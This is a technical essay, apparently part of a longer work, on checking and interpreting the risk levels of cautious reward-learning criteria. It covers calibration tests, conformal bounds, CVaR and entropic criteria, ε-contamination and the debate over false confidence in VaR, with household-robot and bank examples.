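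A year of daily outcomes can easily fail to reveal that the stated level is wrong by a factor of two. But the bank can keep recording losses, and they come from the same portfolio whose risk it estimated. A household robot produces no daily figure for its return under R*. Its owners could rate each day's work, but if they overlook a problem when they give demonstrations, they may overlook it in their ratings too.

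Counting how often the return falls below the bound checks only VaR. To check CVaR, the designer would also need to know how far below the bound it fell each time, and at a 5 percent level, 100 tasks provide only about five such cases.

### Held-out comparisons

Developers of language models can set aside some human comparisons and see whether the reward model predicts them. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods from ETH Zurich, extends this idea from predictions to bounds. Each reward model in the study gives an answer y an estimated reward and an uncertainty u. The lower bound on the reward is the estimate minus a multiple of u, and the upper bound is the estimate plus the same multiple. The study combines these into a lower bound on the probability that people prefer y to another answer y′:

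lower bound = σ( lowest plausible reward of y − highest plausible reward of y′ )

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Nobody can observe the true probability for a single pair, so the study groups pairs with similar lower bounds into bins and compares the average bound in each bin with how often people preferred y:

bound error = Σ (share of pairs in the bin) × max( average lower bound − observed frequency, 0 )

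The measure is one-sided and counts only lower bounds that are too high. If the average lower bound in a bin is 0.60 and people preferred y in 57 percent of its pairs, the bin's error is 0.03 times its share of all pairs. If they preferred y in 70 percent, the error is zero. Upper bounds need no separate calculation, because an upper bound for one order of the pair gives a lower bound for the other.

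On RewardBench, a set of difficult comparisons, the methods had bound errors below 0.01 with two Qwen3 base models (0.6 and 4 billion parameters). The ordinary calibration error, which counts predictions that are too high or too low, was below 0.1. Across all the models and training sets, the bound error was typically below 0.04, but it rose sharply for one type of ensemble built on a 32-billion-parameter model. The smaller models mostly gave probabilities near 0.5 and were slightly overconfident otherwise.

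The study had also chosen its settings partly for good calibration. Using about 1,000 validation comparisons from another dataset, *UltraFeedback*, it kept only settings with a calibration error of at most 0.05 and a bound error of at most 0.01, then ranked those by how often they were confidently right or wrong. RewardBench is still a fair test because it wasn't used to choose the settings. But the result applies to carefully tuned models, so a designer who skips the tuning shouldn't expect the same figures.

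A low bound error also does not guarantee a correct risk level, because a model that always gives a lower bound of 0 has no bound error. Averaging within bins can hide failures too. Suppose a bin's lower bound is 0.60, and the true probability is 0.90 for half its pairs and 0.40 for the rest. The average is 0.65, so the bin has no error, although half its bounds are too high.

The bounds were also wide. Two of the methods use a multiple of 2. If the errors on the two answers are independent and normal, each with standard deviation u, the combined bound lies 4u below the estimated difference, which has a standard deviation of 1.41u. The nominal level is then about 0.2 percent, so the bounds could be quite overconfident before the measure registered an error.

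A search for high-scoring answers can find errors that barely affect these averages. If a reward model badly overrates one answer in 1,000, only about two comparisons in 1,000 include such an answer, so the calibration error barely changes. A search over 12,500 answers, the largest in the experiments by Coste and colleagues, would include about 12 of these overrated answers and probably select one. *RewardUQ* leaves out tests under reinforcement learning to study the uncertainty estimates on their own. Its good results on ordinary answers are therefore weak evidence that the estimates are reliable for answers a policy learns to write when trained against the reward.

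### Widening the posterior

If checks show that a posterior is too narrow, the designer can widen it by tempering, which means raising the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

P_η(R | D) ∝ P(D | R)^η · P(R)

At η = 0.25, four observations count as much as one did before. With a flat prior and a normal posterior, tempering leaves the estimate unchanged and divides the standard deviation by √η. If the original standard deviation was half the correct one, η = 0.25 doubles it and lowers the achieved level from 21 percent to 5 percent. If the estimate is also too high by half the correct standard deviation, the level falls only from 37 percent to 13 percent, because tempering doesn't correct the bias.

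Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm chooses η by testing how well each candidate predicts the data. For each candidate, it goes through the observations in order, computes the tempered posterior from the earlier ones, and measures the average loss when a random draw from that posterior predicts the next observation. It keeps the η with the lowest total loss. SafeBayes restored good predictions in the polynomial experiment by Grünwald and van Ommen.

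Good prediction and correct coverage can require different values of η. One example is the model that assumes readings have a standard deviation of 1 when it is really 2. With a flat prior, the posterior mean is the same for every η, and a smaller η only scatters the draws more widely around it. Wider scatter makes the average prediction worse, so SafeBayes keeps η = 1, and the 5 percent bound still fails 21 percent of the time. SafeBayes would also leave the robot's one-weight model unchanged, because that model already predicts the person's choices between the old paths perfectly.

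A designer with enough known-reward tasks can instead count how often the bound fails on them, and multiply the spread by whatever factor brings the failure rate to 5 percent. This can even compensate for an average bias. But a single factor is right only on average. Suppose the posterior's spread is correct on half the tasks and too small by a factor of two on the rest. Multiplying every spread by 1.59 gives an average failure rate of 5 percent, but the rate is 0.4 percent on the first half and 9.5 percent on the second. If a search favours policies that resemble the second half, the corrected bound still fails almost twice as often as stated.

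### Recalibrating against measured outcomes

In mathematics, developers can check a reward model's scores against a substitute that is almost as good as the truth. A process reward model scores a partly finished solution, and developers often read the score as the probability that the language model will reach the correct answer. They can estimate that probability by having the language model finish the solution many times and calculating the fraction of its answers that are correct.

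Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, made such measurements and found that process reward models were overconfident, most of all with weak language models and hard problems. To correct this, they collected partial solutions to 500 training problems and retrained the reward model's last layer to predict several quantiles of the success probability. For the 10 percent quantile, the training loss weights overestimates nine times as heavily as underestimates, so it is lowest when the true success probability falls below the prediction 10 percent of the time.

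The table gives some of their results for two sets of problems, MATH500 and the harder AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025. The ordinary calibration error weights each bin of predictions by its size, while the error in the last two columns weights all bins equally.

| Problems and language model | Error before | Error after | Equal weights, before | Equal weights, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.279 | 0.184 |
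| MATH500, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| AIME, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.284 | 0.078 | 0.458 | 0.399 |
| AIME, R1-Qwen-7B | 0.508 | 0.069 | 0.368 | 0.126 |

Most of these gains are large, and they extend to competition problems harder than those in the training set. Simpler corrections, which apply the same adjustment to every score, often worked for weak models whose scores were all too high but typically failed on AIME. Some of the AIME figures make the predictions look better than they are, though. Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4 percent of these problems per attempt, so a reward model that always predicts nearly zero would have a tiny calibration error. Park and colleagues note that a predictor can score well on such measures by giving the same answer to everything. The errors in the table are also for the median prediction, so they don't show how often the 10 percent quantile fails.

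An experiment on saving computation indirectly tests the low quantile. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a chance C of at least one success is ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p), rounded up. At C = 0.99 and p = 0.1, this is 44 attempts. If a model overstates p as 0.5, the formula gives only 7 attempts, and the actual chance of at least one success is 52 percent.

Park and colleagues put the 10 percent quantile into this formula, with a maximum of 64 attempts. Llama-3.2-1B solved 47.6 percent of MATH500 problems when it always made 64 attempts. With the original scores, the formula gave about one attempt per problem, and accuracy fell to 22.8 percent. With the recalibrated quantile, the model made about 41 attempts on average and solved 46.2 percent.

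The correction works because a computer can check the final answer. When the reward function is supposed to represent what a household wants, repeated attempts never reveal the true return, so the quantile can only be trained on people's judgements.

### Conformal bounds

Conformal prediction uses past errors to bound the next one, without assuming that the reward posterior or the model of the demonstrator is correct. Suppose the designer has n calibration cases with both an estimated and a true return. The designer computes how much each estimate overstates the true return, sorts these amounts from lowest to highest and takes the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Subtracting it from a new estimate gives a bound that exceeds the true return with probability at most α.

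The proof requires only that the n old cases and the new one be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally probable. The new overstatement is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking. At α = 0.05 the smallest usable n is 19, and the bound is then the largest of the 19 overstatements. The guarantee is an average over cases and calibration sets, so the bound may hold far more often for easy cases than for hard ones.

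Park and colleagues use a version of this argument to guarantee a success probability of at least C(1 − β̃), where β̃ is the quantile level adjusted for the size of the held-out sample. With C = 0.99 and a 10 percent quantile, the guarantee is at most 89 percent. It also assumes unlimited attempts.

Optimisation breaks exchangeability, so a conformal guarantee that is correct for an ordinary answer doesn't cover one selected for its high score. Suppose the designer calibrates on many ordinary answers, whose errors are normal with standard deviation σ, so that the margin is 1.645σ. If the designer then keeps the highest-scoring of 100 equally good answers, the bound fails 99.4 percent of the time, as it did for the highest of 100 policies.

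Including the search in the calibration solves this problem. For each calibration prompt, the designer generates 100 answers, picks the highest-scoring one and measures how much the score overstates that answer's true value. The prompts are exchangeable even though the answers aren't, so the bound holds again, with a margin of 3.28σ. But it holds only for that search, and if the designer later searches 1,000 answers with the same margin, it fails 40 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning is harder to handle because each update changes the policy's answers. The designer would need new calibration cases from the final policy, and if the results led to another round of training, those cases would be out of date too.

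Every calibration case also needs a true value. Human ratings can be used in its place, but the guarantee then covers only the ratings. If the raters and the reward model both give two extra points to answers written as lists, the measured overstatement is zero and the bound does not correct the error.

Conformal methods have only recently reached reward learning, and *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) notes that they are rarely used in preference learning. It weights the training loss by conformal estimates of how reliable each answer is. These weights can make training less sensitive to unreliable answers, but they don't bound the trained policy's return.

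*LatentCP-DPO* (2026) comes closer to a cautious criterion. It builds conformal uncertainty sets for the difference in reward between answers and trains the policy pessimistically over those sets. Comparisons show only which answer people preferred, so any claim about the size of the difference depends on a model such as Bradley-Terry. The paper bounds how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one, separating the part due to conformal uncertainty from the part due to limited optimisation data. It also proves that, in the worst case, the conformal error can persist however many unlabelled examples the designer adds for optimisation, so these can't replace better calibration data. There seems to be no comparable conformal method for inverse reinforcement learning yet.

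### Two noisy judges

Members of an ensemble can't reveal an error they all share, so any check on that error needs outside evidence, and a single noisy judge makes the shared error look larger than it is. Afrin and Shihab propose using two judges, which they call anchors. For each of m prompts, the designer draws two answers at random and subtracts each anchor's score from the ensemble's score for both. Let Δ₁ be the change in this gap from one answer to the other according to the first anchor, and Δ₂ the same for the second. The estimated variance of the ensemble's error is

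v̂ = (1/2m) · Σ Δ₁Δ₂

Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes any offset that applies to the whole prompt. Multiplying the two anchors' gaps removes the anchors' noise on average, if the anchors' errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the ensemble's error. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, the two-anchor estimate stayed within 0.002 of the truth at every noise level, while the one-anchor estimate grew with the anchor's noise.

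To turn the estimate into a certificate, Afrin and Shihab add a margin for having only m pairs. When all scores lie between 0 and 1, the margin is 4·√( ln(1/δ) / 2m ), where δ is the accepted risk that the true variance is still higher. If v is the resulting upper limit, then with probability at least 1 − δ′, apart from that risk, the chosen answer's error is at most

√( 2v · ln(K/δ′) ) + (2/3) · ln(K/δ′)

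after a search over K answers. The error here excludes the prompt's offset. The second term allows for rare, large errors, since the theorem doesn't assume that errors are normal.

Afrin and Shihab tried this on the school mathematics problems, with an exact check of the final answer as one anchor and a reward model as the other. With 80 pairs and δ = 0.025, the margin was 0.61, while the median estimate of the variance was 0.017. The certificate was valid but useless, because in all 855 combinations of panel, rule and search size, its bound on the error was no tighter than the range the scores allow. They calculate that reducing the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

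Even that would not have been enough here, because with 32 answers and δ′ = 0.025 the second term alone is 4.8, and the error can never exceed 2. The tighter formula in the paper's appendix also gives no bound below 2 when the variance is exactly 0.017. If the designer could justify assuming tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with that variance, the bound would be about 0.49. The certificate therefore needs more pairs and either a narrower range of possible errors or some knowledge of the tail.

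Where a computer can check the answers, a designer can instead run the intended search on a few hundred problems and measure how much the winning scores exceed the true scores, which takes less work. The two-anchor method is more attractive for open-ended tasks, where no exact check exists, but its assumptions are hardest to defend there. If both anchors score lists too high by as much as the ensemble does, the error cancels out of both gaps and the estimated variance is too low. Afrin and Shihab also compared two reward models from different families as possible anchors. The rank correlation between the two models' scores was 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

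## What the risk level can still mean without calibration

Designers will often have to use an α whose failure rate nobody has checked. Such an α can still have a definite meaning, either as a limit on how far an imagined adversary may distort the posterior or as a setting that worked on earlier tasks. These two interpretations protect against different errors, and neither establishes how often a bound will hold.

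### A limit on reweighting

CVaR has a second definition that doesn't mention a tail. Imagine an adversary who changes the probabilities in the posterior before the designer computes the mean return. The adversary multiplies the probability of each reward function by a weight ξ between 0 and 1/α, and the new probabilities must still sum to 1. The lowest mean return the adversary can reach is exactly the CVaR:

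CVaR_α(π) = min over ξ of E[ ξ(R) · V(π, R) ], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

To prove this, let v be the VaR. Let ξ* be 1/α where the return is below v, 0 where it is above v, and whatever makes the average weight 1 where it equals v. The mean return under ξ* is then the average of the worst α share, which is the CVaR. For any other permitted ξ,

E[ξV] − E[ξ*V] = E[ (ξ − ξ*)(V − v) ]

because both weights average 1 and the terms in v cancel. Where V is below v, ξ* is already at its maximum, so neither bracket is positive. Where V is above v, ξ* is zero, so neither bracket is negative. The product is therefore never negative, and no permitted ξ gives a lower mean than ξ*.

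At α = 0.05, the adversary can make any reward function up to 20 times as likely. In the lawn example, each of the 40 sampled reward functions has a probability of 2.5 percent, so the adversary can raise the two worst for the short route to 50 percent each, which gives that route's CVaR of −10.5.

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states this form of CVaR for returns. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) applies it to errors in the model of the environment. An adversary changes the transition probabilities at every step, but the product of the multipliers along any trajectory can't exceed 1/α. This limit makes the criterion much less conservative than one that lets the adversary choose the worst transition probabilities at every step.

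On this reading, α = 0.05 means that the expected return is at least the CVaR if no reward function should have more than 20 times the probability that the posterior gives it. A designer can at least argue about whether a factor of 20 is enough, and often it isn't. For example, the designer might set the rationality parameter c to 50 when the right value is 10. Then a single action that is worse than the best by 0.1 under R* makes R* about 55 times too unlikely, relative to a reward function under which the action was best.

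The protection also shrinks as data accumulates. For a normal posterior, a factor of 20 lets the adversary lower the mean by 2.06 posterior standard deviations, and the standard deviation gets smaller with more data. The adversary also can't add a reward function that the posterior excludes, because 20 times a probability of zero is still zero. For the second gravel path, which the robot overrates because its model has no weight for quiet, the adversary would need a factor of about 10¹³⁷ to bring the mean advantage down to its true value.

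In an ensemble of five, each member starts with a weight of 0.2, so multiplying the lowest-scoring member's weight by 5 gives it all the weight. Any α of 0.2 or less therefore gives the minimum score, and a designer who reports 0.05 could equally have reported 0.001.

### A price on departures from the posterior

Instead of limiting the adversary, the designer can charge for each change. Hahami and colleagues let the adversary pick any distribution Q over an answer's reward r, at a price of β for each unit of KL divergence between Q and the posterior p. The answer's effective reward is

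r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

To find the minimum, write Z for E_p[exp(−r/β)] and let Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / Z. This is the posterior tilted towards low rewards. Writing out KL(Q ‖ Q*) and rearranging gives

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β · ln Z

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The adversary's best choice is therefore Q*, which leaves

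r̃ = −β · ln E_p[ exp(−r/β) ]

This is the entropic criterion. Hahami and colleagues show that three common ways of combining ensemble scores are special cases or approximations of it. When β is very large, any change costs too much and r̃ is the mean. When β approaches zero, changes are almost free and r̃ is the lowest score of any member. In between, expanding the logarithm gives

r̃ = mean − variance/(2β) + terms for skewness and heavier tails

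For a normal distribution the extra terms vanish, and r̃ is exactly the mean minus a variance penalty.

They illustrate the criterion with ten reward models. Eight rate a suspect answer highly and two flag it. Suppose the eight give it 4 and the two give it 0, so the mean is 3.2.

| Price β | Adversary's weight on the two low scores | Entropic criterion | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
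| 10 | 27% | 3.06 | 3.06 |
| 2 | 65% | 2.35 | 2.49 |
| 1 | 93% | 1.54 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | Nearly 100% | 0.40 | −2.49 |

At β = 0.25 the variance penalty pushes the effective reward below 0, which is lower than any ensemble member scored the answer. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the members' scores could justify such a value. They still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because the higher-order terms can't be estimated well from only a few members.

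Moving all the probability onto the worst 5 percent has a KL divergence of ln 20, or about 3, so the entropic criterion penalizes the adversary by 3β for this move, and CVaR applies no penalty. But β is in units of reward, so its meaning depends on the scale of the reward model. If every score in the table doubled, the mean would double, while the entropic criterion at β = 1 would rise only from 1.54 to 1.61.

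β is still not a probability. By default, Hahami and colleagues set it equal to the coefficient that training already uses to keep the policy close to the original language model. They say the two have distinct roles and are tied together for simplicity, so the default doesn't reflect evidence about how wrong the rewards are. They also derive a mirror-image formula from a Bayesian argument without an adversary. In that version uncertainty raises the effective reward, so the caution comes from the decision to guard against an adversary.

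In practice, designers who use a variance penalty multiply the variance by a coefficient λ that they tune. Hahami and colleagues remark that λ "may be absorbing miscalibration". For example, if an ensemble's standard deviations are all half the correct size, its variances are a quarter of the correct size, and a λ four times the theoretical 1/(2β) restores the right penalty. They add that calibration becomes essential when λ is fixed at 1/(2β). Even tuning can't correct an error that every ensemble member shares, because such an error adds nothing to the variance.

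### A setting that worked on other tasks

The designer can also tune α like any other setting, by trying several values on tasks with known reward functions and keeping the one whose policies score best. This supports the claim that, on tasks like these, policies chosen at this α did better than policies chosen by the mean, but it doesn't support a claim about probability.

Suppose the designer ranks policies by the mean minus k standard deviations, and k = 1 works best. For normal posteriors, this corresponds to α = 16 percent. If the posteriors had the same means but half the standard deviations, k = 2 would give every policy the same score as before. The designer would make the same choices, but α would be 2.3 percent.

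Balch and colleagues similarly allow that the computed probability of a satellite collision could, in theory, serve as a test statistic, a number that an operator compares with a threshold chosen for its error rates, but not directly as a measure of risk. A tuned α, like a collision threshold, may stop working when the amount of data or the task changes. In Javed and colleagues' experiments, for instance, the best λ differed from task to task.

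Bank regulators have used a setting of this kind for decades. Jorion, in *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems* (2002), describes how the Basel rules took a bank's 1 percent VaR over ten trading days, averaged it over 60 days and multiplied it by at least 3. If losses were normally distributed with mean zero, they would exceed three times the VaR about once in 700 billion ten-day periods. The multiplier makes sense as a safety margin for a model that may be wrong, even though the probability it implies is too small to be believable.

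### A set of posteriors

A designer who distrusts a single posterior can work with a set of them. In *ε-contamination*, a standard tool of robust Bayesian statistics, the set contains every distribution of the form

(1 − ε) · P + ε · Q

where P is the stated distribution and Q can be anything. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, describe ε as the amount of error in P that the analyst thinks possible.

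Suppose the posterior P is contaminated, so that the distribution over reward functions is (1 − ε)P + εQ, where Q can be any distribution. P puts at most 5 percent of its probability below the 5th-percentile bound, and Q might put all of its probability there, so the chance that the return falls below the bound is at most (1 − ε) · 5% + ε. A slightly larger set contains every distribution that differs from P by at most ε in the probability of any event. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) notes that this set includes all the contaminated distributions. For the larger set, a nominal 5 percent bound guarantees only that the chance of a return below it is at most 5% + ε.

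If ε is 3 percent, the designer needs a nominal level of 2 percent to guarantee a true level of at most 5 percent. If ε is above 5 percent, no nominal level is strict enough, and even the lowest return across the sampled reward functions is not guaranteed at the 5 percent level. Contamination can add reward functions that the posterior excludes, which the adversary behind CVaR cannot do, but they can receive at most ε of the probability.

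*Conditional value-at-risk under reward-penalty mechanism with applications to robust portfolio management* (2026) gives the worst-case value-at-risk over all distributions with a known mean and standard deviation. At a 5 percent level, this bound lies 4.36 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 1.645 for a normal distribution. The bound holds for any distribution shape, provided the mean and standard deviation are correct.

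The guarantee is much weaker if the error is in the prior, because demonstrations can magnify it. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, give a formula by Huber for the highest posterior probability of an event A:

highest P(A | D) = ( P(A | D) + ε′r ) / ( 1 + ε′r ), with ε′ = ε/(1 − ε)

Here r is the probability of the demonstrations under the reward function in A that best predicts them, divided by their average probability over the prior.

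In the parcel example, the robot's prior for its single weight has a standard deviation of 5, which falls to 0.2 in the posterior after 100 days. Let A be the event that the advantage of the second gravel path lies below its 5th-percentile bound. Then r is about 8.5, and 1 percent of contamination in the prior can raise the probability of A from 5 to 12 percent. After 10,000 days, it could raise it to 50 percent. More data rules out more reward functions, so a spike of prior probability placed just below the bound receives a larger share of the posterior probability. Al-Labadi and Evans note that the range of possible probabilities can span almost 0 to 1 when the best candidate fits far better than average. Berger and Berliner also study narrower classes of contamination, such as those that leave the prior with a single peak, which rules out isolated spikes.

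If Q can include reward functions with features that the model lacks, the contaminated priors can account for the preference for quiet that the model omits. That preference predicts the person's choices exactly as well as the robot's best weight does. If the misplaced 1 percent of the prior were all on the true reward function, its posterior probability after 100 days would be about 26 percent. Because this exceeds 5 percent, a 5 percent bound that holds for every prior in the set can be no higher than the true advantage of −2.

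Imprecise probability uses similar sets of distributions but interprets them differently. A robust Bayesian usually assumes that one distribution is right and checks how much the answer depends on which one it is. In imprecise probability, the set itself can represent the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one probability function and update it by Bayes' rule. The robust reading suits a company with many customers, whose true reward functions form a real population. The committee may more accurately describe the beliefs of a designer with a single R*.

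Using sets of probability distributions has a drawback called dilation, in which evidence makes beliefs less precise. Suppose a designer assigns a probability of exactly 50 percent to people liking lists, then asks a rater whose chance of answering correctly could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The probability that people like lists becomes equal to that unknown chance if the rater says yes, and to 100 percent minus that chance if the rater says no. Either answer therefore widens the designer's 50 percent to the whole range from 0 to 100 percent. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine whether a different updating rule or a restriction on the permitted sets would help.

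These sets are also starting to appear in working agents. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that averages over hypotheses when it has reason to assign them probabilities and takes the worst case when it doesn't. In a test environment where it had no reason to assign probabilities, its worst-case regret was lower than that of standard agents. The implementation handles only problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state, and somebody still has to decide what goes into the set.

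### The argument about false comfort

People in finance argued about unreliable risk levels in the 1990s. Taleb (1997), in *Against Value-at-Risk*, objected to the "misplaced concreteness" of a single loss figure with a confidence level attached. He thought the methods for estimating tail probabilities were flawed and the figure encouraged untrained people to take risks with shareholders' and taxpayers' money. He predicted that after a collapse, bankers would use it as an alibi to show they had been diligent. He wanted risk managers to list scenarios and the loss in each, and to leave out probabilities until they could estimate them better.

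Jorion (1996), in *Risk2*, accepted that VaR has estimation error and gave methods for measuring it, but still called VaR indispensable. In his 2002 paper, he found it "somewhat astonishing" that users could feel falsely secure, since losses are supposed to exceed VaR with some regularity. He added that critics of risk-based capital rules offered no plausible alternative, because cruder rules can lead banks to take more risk.

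His surprise makes less sense for reward learning. A bank with an accurate 1 percent daily VaR loses more than that figure two or three times a year, so everyone there can see that it is not a maximum. A household never sees its return under R*, so it has no such evidence.

The two sides look different depending on whether the posterior reflects a policy's risk. In the lawn example, three of the 40 sampled reward functions show the risk of the short route. For the second gravel path, whose true advantage over the paved one is −2, nearly all the sampled reward functions give the same wrong answer.

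| Criterion | Short route | Long route | Advantage of second gravel path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.65 | 8.55 | 3.0 |
| CVaR at 0.05 | −10.5 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Entropic, β = 10 | 7.9 | 8.4 | 3.0 |

In the lawn example, CVaR can still favour the long route when the posterior is badly wrong. The three reward functions that penalise grass together have 7.5 percent of the posterior, but the long route would have the higher CVaR if the correct figure were anything above 1.25 percent, split equally among the three. The stated confidence level is more sensitive to such errors. The posterior gives a 2.5 percent chance that the long route earns less than 3, but that chance would be 8.3 percent if the three reward functions deserved 25 percent. A designer who announced 95 percent confidence would then be wrong about the number but would still have avoided a possible return of −15.

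If the posterior is right, the cautious long route earns 2.1 less on average. It has the higher mean only if the probability that grass matters is above 25 percent. A miscalibrated posterior makes it hard to judge whether the tail criterion's protection against bad outcomes is worth the lower average. The experiments in which pessimism beat the mean are better evidence for the defenders, but they mostly involved errors on which the candidate reward functions disagreed.

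With the second gravel path, both criteria recommend the wrong route, so the tail criterion chooses no worse than the mean. The harm comes from how people respond to the stated confidence level. A household might ask its robot to check first if it hears only that the new path looks better, but might not bother if it hears that the path is better with more than 95 percent confidence, even though a single question would have exposed the mistake. Taleb's argument is strongest here, because the stated level replaces a check that would have worked.

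Telling people to distrust every figure also has a downside. In the experiments in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people disregarded an AI more often when it understated its confidence, and their accuracy improved less as a result.

Taleb's list of scenarios would work well for the lawn. The designer can take the worst sampled reward functions and describe them, for example by saying that the short route scores −15 if you mind each square of grass as much as a nine-second delay. The same procedure would not reveal the problem with the second gravel path, because none of the sampled reward functions includes quiet. Reporting the level with its assumptions can work better if the report lists what the model includes. The designer doesn't know that quiet is missing, but can write that the 5 percent level is based only on walking time and gravel.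 A parent who reads that may well think of the child asleep by the window.
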